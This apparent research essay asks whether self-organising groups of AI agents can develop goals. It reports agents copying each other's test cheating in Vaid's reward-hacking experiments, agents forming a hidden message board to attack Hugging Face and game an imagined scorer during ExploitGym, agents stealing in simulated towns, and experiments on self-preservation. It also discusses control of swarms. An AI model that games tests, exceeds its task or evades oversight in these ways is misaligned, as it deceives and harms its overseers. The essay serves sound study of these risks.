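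No explicit goal in this experiment favoured agreement, and no agent stood to gain from it. The models' training had already given them a tendency to follow the majority, which was stronger in some than in others. Other trained tendencies interfered with the experiment. When the researchers called the options "Yes" and "No", the models preferred "Yes" so strongly that repeatedly swapping the names couldn't cancel the bias. The researchers therefore had to find names between which the models had almost no preference.

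Self-organisation determined only the choice between k and z, much as an ant colony settles on one of two equally long branches. De Marzo told Öz (2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*) that the experiment shows one basic ingredient of teamwork but not an ability to collaborate on complicated work. The agents had no work to divide and no wrong majority to resist.

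### Roles that nobody assigned

Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes an experiment of the same name by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler, who placed hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated landscape that contained materials. The agents designed objects and wrote programs to control them, using a fixed set of action types. A simulator determined whether the objects worked. It also tested them after the researchers had removed the agents, under disturbances the agents hadn't seen.

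Each agent could observe only its surroundings and the traces that others had left. Even so, the agents came to specialise as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and they changed roles as the group's technology matured. When agents reused a technology, they had usually found the object itself rather than received a message about it. This is a form of stigmergy that uses working machines instead of scent. An agent could also read and rerun the program that controlled an object, so later agents inherited something that already worked.

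The researchers compared these societies with agents that searched alone, keeping the best result from many separate attempts. The societies produced a wider range of technologies that better withstood disturbances, but isolated search remained competitive at finding the single strongest object. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) quotes the researchers as calling this "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

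Lost variety may be one reason for the limit. Suppose each independent attempt has a 2% chance of producing an outstanding design. A hundred isolated agents then have an 87% chance of producing at least one. If a hundred agents that copy and repair one another's work explore only as widely as 20 isolated agents, their chance is 33%. Sharing has to improve the individual attempts a good deal to make up for this. It has a clearer advantage when the aim is to keep many things working, because isolated agents can't repair one another's work.

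Nobody gave these agents roles, but the researchers chose the materials, the possible actions and the tests that an object had to pass. The underlying models had also learned from human writing, including a lot about explorers, builders and caretakers. The role names describe what the agents did, so they are closer to ascribed goals than to evidence that an agent had an internal goal of taking care of something.

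Other groups have organised themselves much less usefully. Tyson (2026) reports in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* that teams of 50 agents with that shared goal became paralysed by bureaucracy and failed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that working in a group can stop helping as models improve.

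### Five towns with the same rules

If a group's behaviour came mainly from its rules of interaction, replacing the model behind the agents should make little difference. In *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the New York company Emergence AI describes five simulated towns that differed only in the underlying model. Each town had ten agents with the same roles, such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator, and the same starting conditions.

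Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results of a 15-day experiment. The agents had personalities, memories, goals and more than 120 tools, some of which allowed theft and violence. They could vote to change the town's laws, but nothing enforced those laws. They also had to earn a digital currency, and an agent that ran out of energy died.

| Model behind the agents | Survivors | Crimes | Course of events |
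| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | Agents approved almost every proposal |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| GPT | 0 of 10 | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | All died within four days |
| A mixture of the four | 3 of 10 | 352 | Two agents formed an alliance, burned down public buildings and fell out |

The GPT agents discussed plans for cooperation but didn't earn what they needed to survive. They had a survival rule but, unlike the units in Zare's RECLAIM framework, they didn't reproduce or receive further training. The rule couldn't make up for what the models lacked.

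The agents' behaviour depended on the other agents around them as well as on the model. Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own town, turned to theft and intimidation in the town they shared with agents running on other models.

These results are suggestive, but each condition had only one town, so chance may explain some of the differences. Emergence AI notes that long-term coordination tends either to lock in or to fail completely. In a second run, the GPT town might have survived if one agent had started earning early enough for the others to copy it.

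### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much better-controlled evidence. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of the experiments in advance.

Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. The expected answer in one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking these rules, which is a form of reward hacking.

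Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid describes this cheating as spontaneous but also traces it to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore depended on what people had told the agents about how the system would judge their work.

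The behaviour then spread through the record. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With a single accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not be as resistant, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

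Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, because it shows them a method that works, or for both reasons. To test the first explanation, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that the method mattered too, since no honest program could pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

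Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

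The comparison of 44% with 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with a planted record, because Vaid chose where to place the first cheater but not who cheated after that. An agent with a cheating neighbour was more likely to be in a network, or a late round, where cheating was already common for other reasons.

Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

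The cheating spread much as an ant trail forms, because each cheat left a trace that made the next one more likely. Unlike ants, every agent in these experiments had two explicit goals, to write a program that passed the tests and to obey the rules, and the faulty test made them incompatible. Nobody gave the group the goal of cheating, but the record gave agents evidence about which goal they could ignore.

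### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike the agents in Vaid's teams, those tested in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) didn't know they had teammates. Two of the four agents each held half of a computation, and the other two had tasks they could complete alone. All four could write to the same store, but nobody told them to collaborate or that the store was shared. They could still coordinate through it. The controls gave each agent a private store or none, and the experiment covered nine models from three companies.

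Something similar had already happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning to reconstruct what happened (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

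Each agent had instructions to attack a target program using only one particular weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken this way, which nobody had intended. Many agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one began to leave messages there.

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this unsanctioned message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers.

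The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they held back because they assumed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents' largest projects were therefore attempts to satisfy a nonexistent selection criterion that they had inferred from a research paper.

The agents developed a good deal of organisation in about four days. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents introduced conventions for reserving shared resources and vetoing plans. Two seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and the second version spread. Some agents near the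 end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only other agents, sometimes after a recruiter had pressured them.

The coordination also sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when none replied. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined.

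METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is plausible, particularly for experiments in which one agent had to give up its own chances so that others could learn something. But the incident had no comparison group, and METR says it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes.

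Nobody at OpenAI planned the message board, appointed the coordinators or wanted the attack, but every agent had an explicit goal and expected a score. Many of them faced the same obstacle in the impossible tasks, so a general way to cheat would have helped them all. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

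### Swarm or tribe?

Many accounts call these agents a swarm. The essay *AI: the swarm is here* argues that they pooled memory, discoveries and work into a form of collective cognition, which requires no consciousness in the agents or the group.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks "swarm" is the wrong word. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as birds do when they stay close to those around them. Morris argues that human groups developed three further habits. People imitated their peers, which created norms. They emulated prestigious members, which created shared ideals and a willingness to sacrifice. They also preserved the ways of the past, which created institutions. Morris finds counterparts to all three habits on the message board, including commands such as HOLD and VETO, the risky experiments, and a digital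 signature system that agents adopted after one accidentally impersonated another.

Morris is right that the Hugging Face group doesn't meet the usual definition of swarm intelligence, because its members could plan and several became coordinators. The group was still self-organised, because its coordinators emerged from the interaction and none of them directed the whole. Vaid's networks fit the definition better in one respect, since each agent saw only six neighbours and none was in charge.

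The case for calling the agents a "tribe" is weaker where Morris makes claims that go beyond how they organised themselves. He says they were becoming conscious of themselves as a community and went through the same steps as human culture, only much faster. The agents wrote about a "collective", but a model trained on human text could use the word without any such awareness. Human groups had to invent vetoes, mailboxes and signatures, whereas these agents had learned about them in training, which would explain why two agents came up with mailboxes within hours of each other.

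Whether people see such a group as a swarm or a tribe could affect how they try to stop it. Morris notes that a swarm has no leader to remove, though its members may follow a few compromised ones into disaster. If the agents on the message board were more like a tribe, removing their coordinators might have broken up the group. The 11 agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, and the attack then died down. But a large share of the other agents stopped at about the same time, so the incident doesn't show whether the attack died down because the coordinators stopped.

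*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses "swarm" more broadly, for populations whose behaviour nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. This definition covers the message board, whatever its internal structure. It also covers Vaid's teams, in which a model that rarely cheated alone did so in nearly every case after seeing a cheat accepted.

### Parts that can already think

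A swarm of ants is interesting partly because the ants are so simple. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which needs to think to do its job. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, discusses the July incident in light of this idea and quotes Minsky's warning that if the parts already have thoughts of their own, "we'll only have gone around in a circle".

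The same problem arises when people use groups of language-model agents as evidence that self-organisation can replace goals. No single part of an ant trail represents the shorter path, so the colony's success has to be explained at the level of the group. Each ExploitGym agent, however, already represented a passing score as a goal. The aim shared by hundreds of such agents therefore needs no further explanation, although their division of labour does.

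These groups do strengthen the weak claim, that self-organisation can help a system whose goals people still specify. Steels had to work out every rule his robots followed, including how many crumbs to drop. The agents in SwarmWorld and on the message board divided up the work themselves, because each could reason about what was missing. A designer who uses capable agents can therefore leave roles, conventions and plans unspecified. But the agents on the message board also used this freedom to break OpenAI's rules in pursuit of the score it had set.

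Testing the strong claim would require removing the goals while keeping the interaction. Leaving out the instructions wouldn't be enough, because the models' trained tendencies would remain. De Marzo and colleagues' agents, for example, followed the majority without being told to. Untrained networks would lack these tendencies, but they produce random tokens.

According to the formula for the majority force, if that force were 0, every agent would choose at random, whatever its friends had chosen. The lists and the repeated choices would be the same, but the probability that 50 agents were unanimous at a given moment would be about 2 in a million billion. The interaction produces agreement only because it amplifies a tendency that each agent already has. These agents acquired their tendency to follow a majority through training towards targets that developers had written, whereas ants acquired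 their tendency to follow a trail through natural selection.

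## Can goals arise in a system that was given none?

According to an influential argument about advanced AI, any sufficiently capable agent will end up acting as if it had a goal, almost regardless of where its tendencies came from. Otherwise it would waste resources, which a capable agent would avoid doing.

### The money pump

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose this person has an apple and will pay 1p for any swap they like:

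1. They pay 1p to swap the apple for a quince.
2. They pay 1p to swap the quince for a pear.
3. They pay 1p to swap the pear for an apple.

The agent now has the apple it started with and 3p less. After 100 rounds it has lost £3. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) charges only for the last of the three trades, which is enough to leave the agent worse off.

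Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this to the claim that an agent is open to some such loss unless it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent that satisfies them acts as if it gave every outcome a number and maximised the average. Writers on AI risk have often inferred from this that a very capable machine would look goal-directed, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

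*There are no coherence theorems* objects that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't mention exploitation, and money-pump arguments for the axioms need further assumptions. The essay concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg, with or without an extra £1, against a lost wedding album. It might swap the egg and £1 for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose £1. But it can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under some plausible assumptions, this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

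An agent can therefore avoid waste without ranking everything. But the agent in this example still has preferences, so the objection weakens the claim that capable agents maximise utility more than the claim that they have goals.

Language models are already capable without being coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a test by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms, and an observation by Chadwick and colleagues that money pumps can exploit the models' circular preferences. Models that reasoned more before answering complied with the axioms substantially better, so coherence may still grow with capability.

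### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic reply in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Whatever an agent does, an observer can write down a utility function that it maximises perfectly:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a utility function gives a robot a total of 3 for twitching left, right and left again, and at most 2 for any other three movements. A robot that makes those three twitches is an ideal maximiser of this function. No money pump can exploit it, because it doesn't seem to have any preferences a trader could use against it. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Shah thinks such agents could even be intelligent, in that they could contain accurate knowledge of how to change the world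 without acting on it.

One could object that this function treats the robot's own movements as outcomes. A utility function that refers only to states of the world, such as how much money the robot has, would rule out a lot of behaviour. Shah agrees that the theory is more interesting in that case, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system must have such a utility function. Someone would first have to show that the system cares about states of the world, which is close to what the argument is meant to prove.

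Shah concedes that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitches, and expects economic efficiency to favour goal-directed systems by default. This is a good reason to expect machines with goals, but the goals would come from people's demand for useful work, not from intelligence alone.

AI Impacts takes a position in between, in a page written mainly by Katja Grace. Suppose an agent sometimes pays 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes sells a red one for 10, losing 5 blue balls each time it does both. If it notices, it will probably settle on a consistent price, such as 12, and become better at getting balls. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. The pressure to be coherent therefore pushes the agent to pursue what it already wanted more forcefully. This happens only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, loses enough to care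 and can change its preferences. The agent also needs preferences to begin with, so this pressure can't supply its first goal.

### A reward function for a flock

Shah's utility function is deliberately useless for prediction, since an observer has to know what the agent will do before writing the function down. A more informative reward function can also describe a system that pursues no goal.

The Vicsek model is a simple simulation of flocking in which particles move at a constant speed. At each step, every particle turns to the average direction of its neighbours, with a small random error. No particle evaluates its situation or predicts where a turn will lead.

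Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, looked for a reward function that would explain this behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would make agents behave as observed. Much like Demo-Cho, the program repeatedly trained simulated agents on a trial reward, then adjusted the reward to make their flock more like the recorded flock. The flock had 200 members. Each trained agent could sense only the angle between its own direction and its neighbours' average, to about the nearest 10°, and could turn up to 60° either way.

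The program arrived at a high reward for alignment and a low one for misalignment. Agents trained on this reward reproduced the flock, both while it was forming and afterwards. Šošić and colleagues measured alignment by dividing the length of the particles' average velocity by their speed. The result is 1 when all the particles fly the same way and about 0.71 when half fly north and half fly east. By this measure, the trained agents came close to the original flock and did much better than agents trained on a reward the researchers wrote by hand.

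Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that the Vicsek model has no "true" reward. An observer could still predict the flock well by assuming that each particle wants to fly with its neighbours. This goal describes the behaviour accurately, but the only thing in the particles that corresponds to it is an averaging rule. Predicting a system's behaviour well by ascribing a goal to it is therefore not enough to show that the system has an internal goal.

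### How selection could produce a planner

Evolution provides the best evidence that internal goals can arise without a designer. It had no aim, yet it produced animals that plan.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes how a selector inside an animal can stand in for natural selection. If an animal eats a poisonous berry and dies, natural selection removes whatever made it eat the berry. An animal that spits the berry out has an inner selector that rejects the action before it can kill. This selector works much faster than natural selection, but it is only a proxy, so it can also reject a harmless berry that tastes bad.

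Spitting out a berry may be only a reflex. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when selection produces something more like a planner. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that does its own searching, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is an internal goal that can differ from the selection criterion that produced it.

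Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training has no need to produce a planner for it. Search is more useful when an agent meets many different situations. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for the total optimisation that goes into each situation:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the effort available to training, x is the strength of the agent's own search, and f(x) is the effort training needs to produce a search of that strength. N is the number of kinds of situation that each need a different response. All quantities are in bits, and one bit halves the remaining options. The table uses P = 100 and f(x) = x², an arbitrary choice.

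| Kinds of situation (N) | Total without inner search | Best strength of inner search (x) | Total with inner search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Training works best by tuning the agent's responses directly when there are two kinds of situation, and by improving only its ability to search when there are 20. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also expect memory to favour inner search and a penalty on computing time to discourage it. In Zare's RECLAIM, varied data would therefore push units towards planning, while the energy charge for computation would push them away from it.

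This argument doesn't require a person to have written the selection criterion, so it also applies to natural selection, which can produce organisms that plan. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that evolution has already tuned.

In 2019 they had no clear example from machine learning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) think they found one in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's developers trained it by model-free reinforcement learning and didn't give it a planner.

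Taufeeque and colleagues found that parts of the network, which they call path channels, store its future moves. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes it, and when two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the contents of all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by about 58%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41%, while erasing 37 non-path channels reduced it by about 11%. Changing the channels that store box movements made the network take a different action in 86% of cases.

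The network's internal standard also differs from the reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels don't record how long a plan is. The network usually takes short paths because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

This is strong evidence that selection can produce planning that nobody programmed, but weaker evidence about systems without explicit goals, because people wrote the reward for solving puzzles. The goal is also narrow, since the targets are visible on the board and the network plans only to solve these puzzles.

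### Survival and other useful subgoals

If survival is the selection criterion, some of what will emerge is predictable. Suppose two kinds of artificial creature are equally common. One looks for energy before its supply runs low and survives each season 90% of the time. The other doesn't, and survives 80% of the time. If each survivor leaves the same number of copies, the energy-seekers will outnumber the others by more than 10 to 1 after 20 seasons, even if nobody wants this result and neither kind understands it.

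Selection of this kind favours behaviour that keeps a creature going, whether or not the creature represents its own survival. A creature that seeks energy could plan how to get it, or could simply move towards anything warm. The behaviour that selection favours also depends on the exact criterion. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, because natural selection favours survival only as far as it leads to offspring.

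Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom reach a similar prediction through a different argument, often called instrumental convergence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the argument that self-preservation and control over one's environment are useful for achieving almost any other goal. A robot with the goal of delivering parcels has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't deliver anything while off. But as Shah points out, Omohundro starts by defining an AI as a system with goals. The argument explains how one goal leads to others, but not how a system without goals gets its first one.

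The two routes should also lead to different behaviour. The parcel robot has no reason to resist a shutdown that comes after its last delivery, or one that helps the parcels arrive. A creature shaped by survival might resist in both cases, because its tendency to preserve itself doesn't depend on a further task. Hamidi and Deacon similarly treat finding food and keeping a steady temperature as means to an organism's persistence.

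*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with one of its goals. Agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others. For example, more money would help with most people's plans, but many turn down better-paid jobs. This is a good objection to the argument from final goals, but it has less force under selection for survival, where lineages that neglect something essential disappear.

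Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. For example, a ship gives more power than a lorry to someone who wants to cross an ocean, but less to someone who wants to cross a desert. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A survival rule also makes prediction easier, because it specifies which resource matters.

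Language models show some self-preserving behaviour, although developers don't select them for survival in the ordinary sense. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they could gather and share resources, reproduce and attack one another. Their instructions didn't mention survival. When the researchers told them to fetch treasure, all of them complied if the route was safe, but only 33% did if it crossed lethal poison.

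The paper treats this as a survival instinct, but there are at least two other explanations. An agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure, so refusing might serve the task, or at least not hinder it. The models may also have learned to avoid poison from the human-written text they were trained on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews other experiments of this kind and concludes that none demonstrates a drive comparable to an animal's. It considers self-preserving behaviour a side effect of pursuing goals competently in situations that make harmful actions look useful. If so, there may be no separate "survival drive" to remove.

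### Can a group have a goal that no member has?

Honeybees are a better case for collective goals than ants on a trail. When a colony splits, thousands of bees leave and need a new home. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, the swarm consistently agrees on the best site, even though most of the bees never visit any possible site and most of those that do visit only one.

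*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of how this works. For two sites, the share of bees committed to site 1 changes at the rate

dx₁/dt = γ₁xᵤ − α₁x₁ + ρ₁xᵤx₁ − βx₂x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the shares of bees committed to each site, and xᵤ is the uncommitted share. The first term covers bees that discover the site for themselves, and the second covers those that lose interest. The third covers bees that follow a waggle dance, which scouts perform more intensely for a better site. The last covers stop signals, which supporters of one site deliver to dancers for the other.

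Suppose two sites each have the support of 20% of the bees and differ only in recruitment, where ρ is 0.8 for the better site and 0.5 for the other. If γ is 0.1, α is 0.2 and β is 1, support grows at a rate of 0.076 for the better site and 0.04 for the other. The better site then has more dancers, who deliver more stop signals, so its lead grows until it reaches a quorum and the swarm chooses it, although nothing in the equation requires a bee to compare the sites.

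*Temnothorax* ants also choose well among nest sites. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* reports that scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor site and start carrying nestmates once enough ants support a site. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* proposes a simpler account, in which each ant needs only a threshold for accepting a site. If the ants' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 80% of the ants that visit a site of quality 8 will accept it, and half of those that visit a site of quality 5 will.

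The bee swarm is a better candidate for having an internal goal than the foraging ant colony, whose trail only records where ants have walked. The number of bees dancing for a site represents a possible home and guides what the swarm does next. No bee needs the goal of finding the best available site, but each scout has some standard for a good nest that evolved through natural selection. The comparison between sites is therefore a new part of the group's goal, while the standard for judging them is inherited.

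Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, makes a broader claim about cells. If a salamander loses part of a leg, its cells rebuild what is missing and then stop, wherever the cut was. As *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* puts it, no individual cell knows what a finger is. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes "Picasso tadpoles", which Levin's group made by putting the eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. The tadpoles still tended to become largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along paths they never take in ordinary development.

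Levin borrows a test from the psychologist William James, who looked for the ability to reach a fixed end by varying means. The wasp *Paralastor* fails because it goes back to the start of a sequence of actions when its funnel is damaged. The tadpoles seem to pass, since a fixed list of movements would have carried each organ the usual distance in the usual direction and left the face scrambled.

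It is less clear whether the cells represent the face they are building. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026), which develops Levin's approach, says that groups of cells construct a distributed representation of both their current and target shapes. Recovery alone cannot support this claim, because cells that only responded to their neighbours might also settle into a normal face. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* is more cautious about a related idea, that cells navigate a space of possible shapes. It calls this idea a metaphor and defends its use by pointing to the research it encourages. That defence seems sensible, but a metaphor can be useful in biology without showing that cells have a goal in the sense that a planner does.

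### Tests for a goal

Some tests for goals are based on how a system responds to disturbance. Francis Heylighen proposes that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same attractor, a state or pattern it tends towards. From this he derives four traditional signs of a goal: reaching the same end from different starts, correcting for disturbances, using different means, and having parts that work together.

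*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) applies these ideas to a creature in Lenia, a simulation whose local rules can produce moving, self-maintaining patterns. It reports that Lenia meets many of the traditional criteria, even though it has no equivalent of an energy supply, which some accounts of goals require. It is still an open question whether the shape of the region around an attractor is enough to measure goal-directedness. Recovery after a push is a useful sign, but a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from many starting points, so recovery alone would count systems that have no goals.

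A second approach measures performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how much of its ability a model uses for an assigned task:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

In one task, a model had to find the two tallest of several blocks and stack them, using measurements with random errors. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its skill at measuring single blocks implies that it could reach 18 cm. The model has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 3 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

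Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A more lasting problem is that the formula needs an assigned task, so it would give a low score both to a model pursuing some other goal and to a model pursuing none.

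In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They told it to reach a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

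In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Nobody had told it to collect keys, but it may have learned from human text that they are worth having. By Abel and Ho's standard, this looks more like a habit than a goal, because the model didn't adjust when there was nothing to unlock.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, along with several planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. The map matters because an agent with a wrong one can walk away from the real goal while still trying to reach it, and someone who looked only at its behaviour would conclude that it was not pursuing the goal.

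Abel and Ho's account suggests another test, combining two goals. In their example, a rat knows one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals and plans again, it can collect all three.

These tests are much harder to use when nobody gave the system a goal, because the researcher has to guess what to look for. Arghal and colleagues cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) for the argument that behavioural measures break down when goals are vague or several agents interact, and a self-organising system is likely to have both problems. The Vicsek flock would probably score well on a measure that rewards only accurate prediction. Examining a system's internals is more informative,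 but Arghal and colleagues knew which square to search for, and Taufeeque and colleagues knew that Sokoban involves pushing boxes. Biologists could test whether a swarm of bees picks the best home because they already knew what bees need, but researchers might have no such knowledge about a population of evolved programs.

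## What would removing goals change for control and safety?

Researchers who can't tell what a system is pursuing may also struggle to tell when it has gone wrong. An explicit goal can describe people's wishes badly, but it gives researchers something to compare with the system's behaviour. The table lists the tasks involved in keeping a system under control and how each changes when the system organises itself without an explicit goal.

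| Task | Agent with an explicit goal | Self-organising system without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say what is wanted | Write a reward, a loss or an instruction | Choose local rules or surroundings and see what develops |
| Recognise failure | Compare the result with the target, which may itself be wrong | Apply a standard from outside the system |
| Correct it | Change the target and retrain, or give a new instruction | Change the rules or surroundings, with effects that are hard to foresee |
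| Predict behaviour in new conditions | Assume it will pursue the target, which fails if its internal goal differs | Run it in those conditions, or reason from what selection has favoured |
| Stop it | Switch off one program, unless it resists | Switch off every part, which is easy only if one owner controls them all |
| Assign responsibility | Start with whoever wrote the target | Start with whoever chose the rules, who may not have foreseen the result |

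Supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and would outlaw large swarms. The figure is an opinion, and it applies to agents with goals too. But a supervisor who can't follow every agent can still check whether a group has finished an assigned task, whereas if the group has no task, the supervisor has to decide what counts as going wrong.

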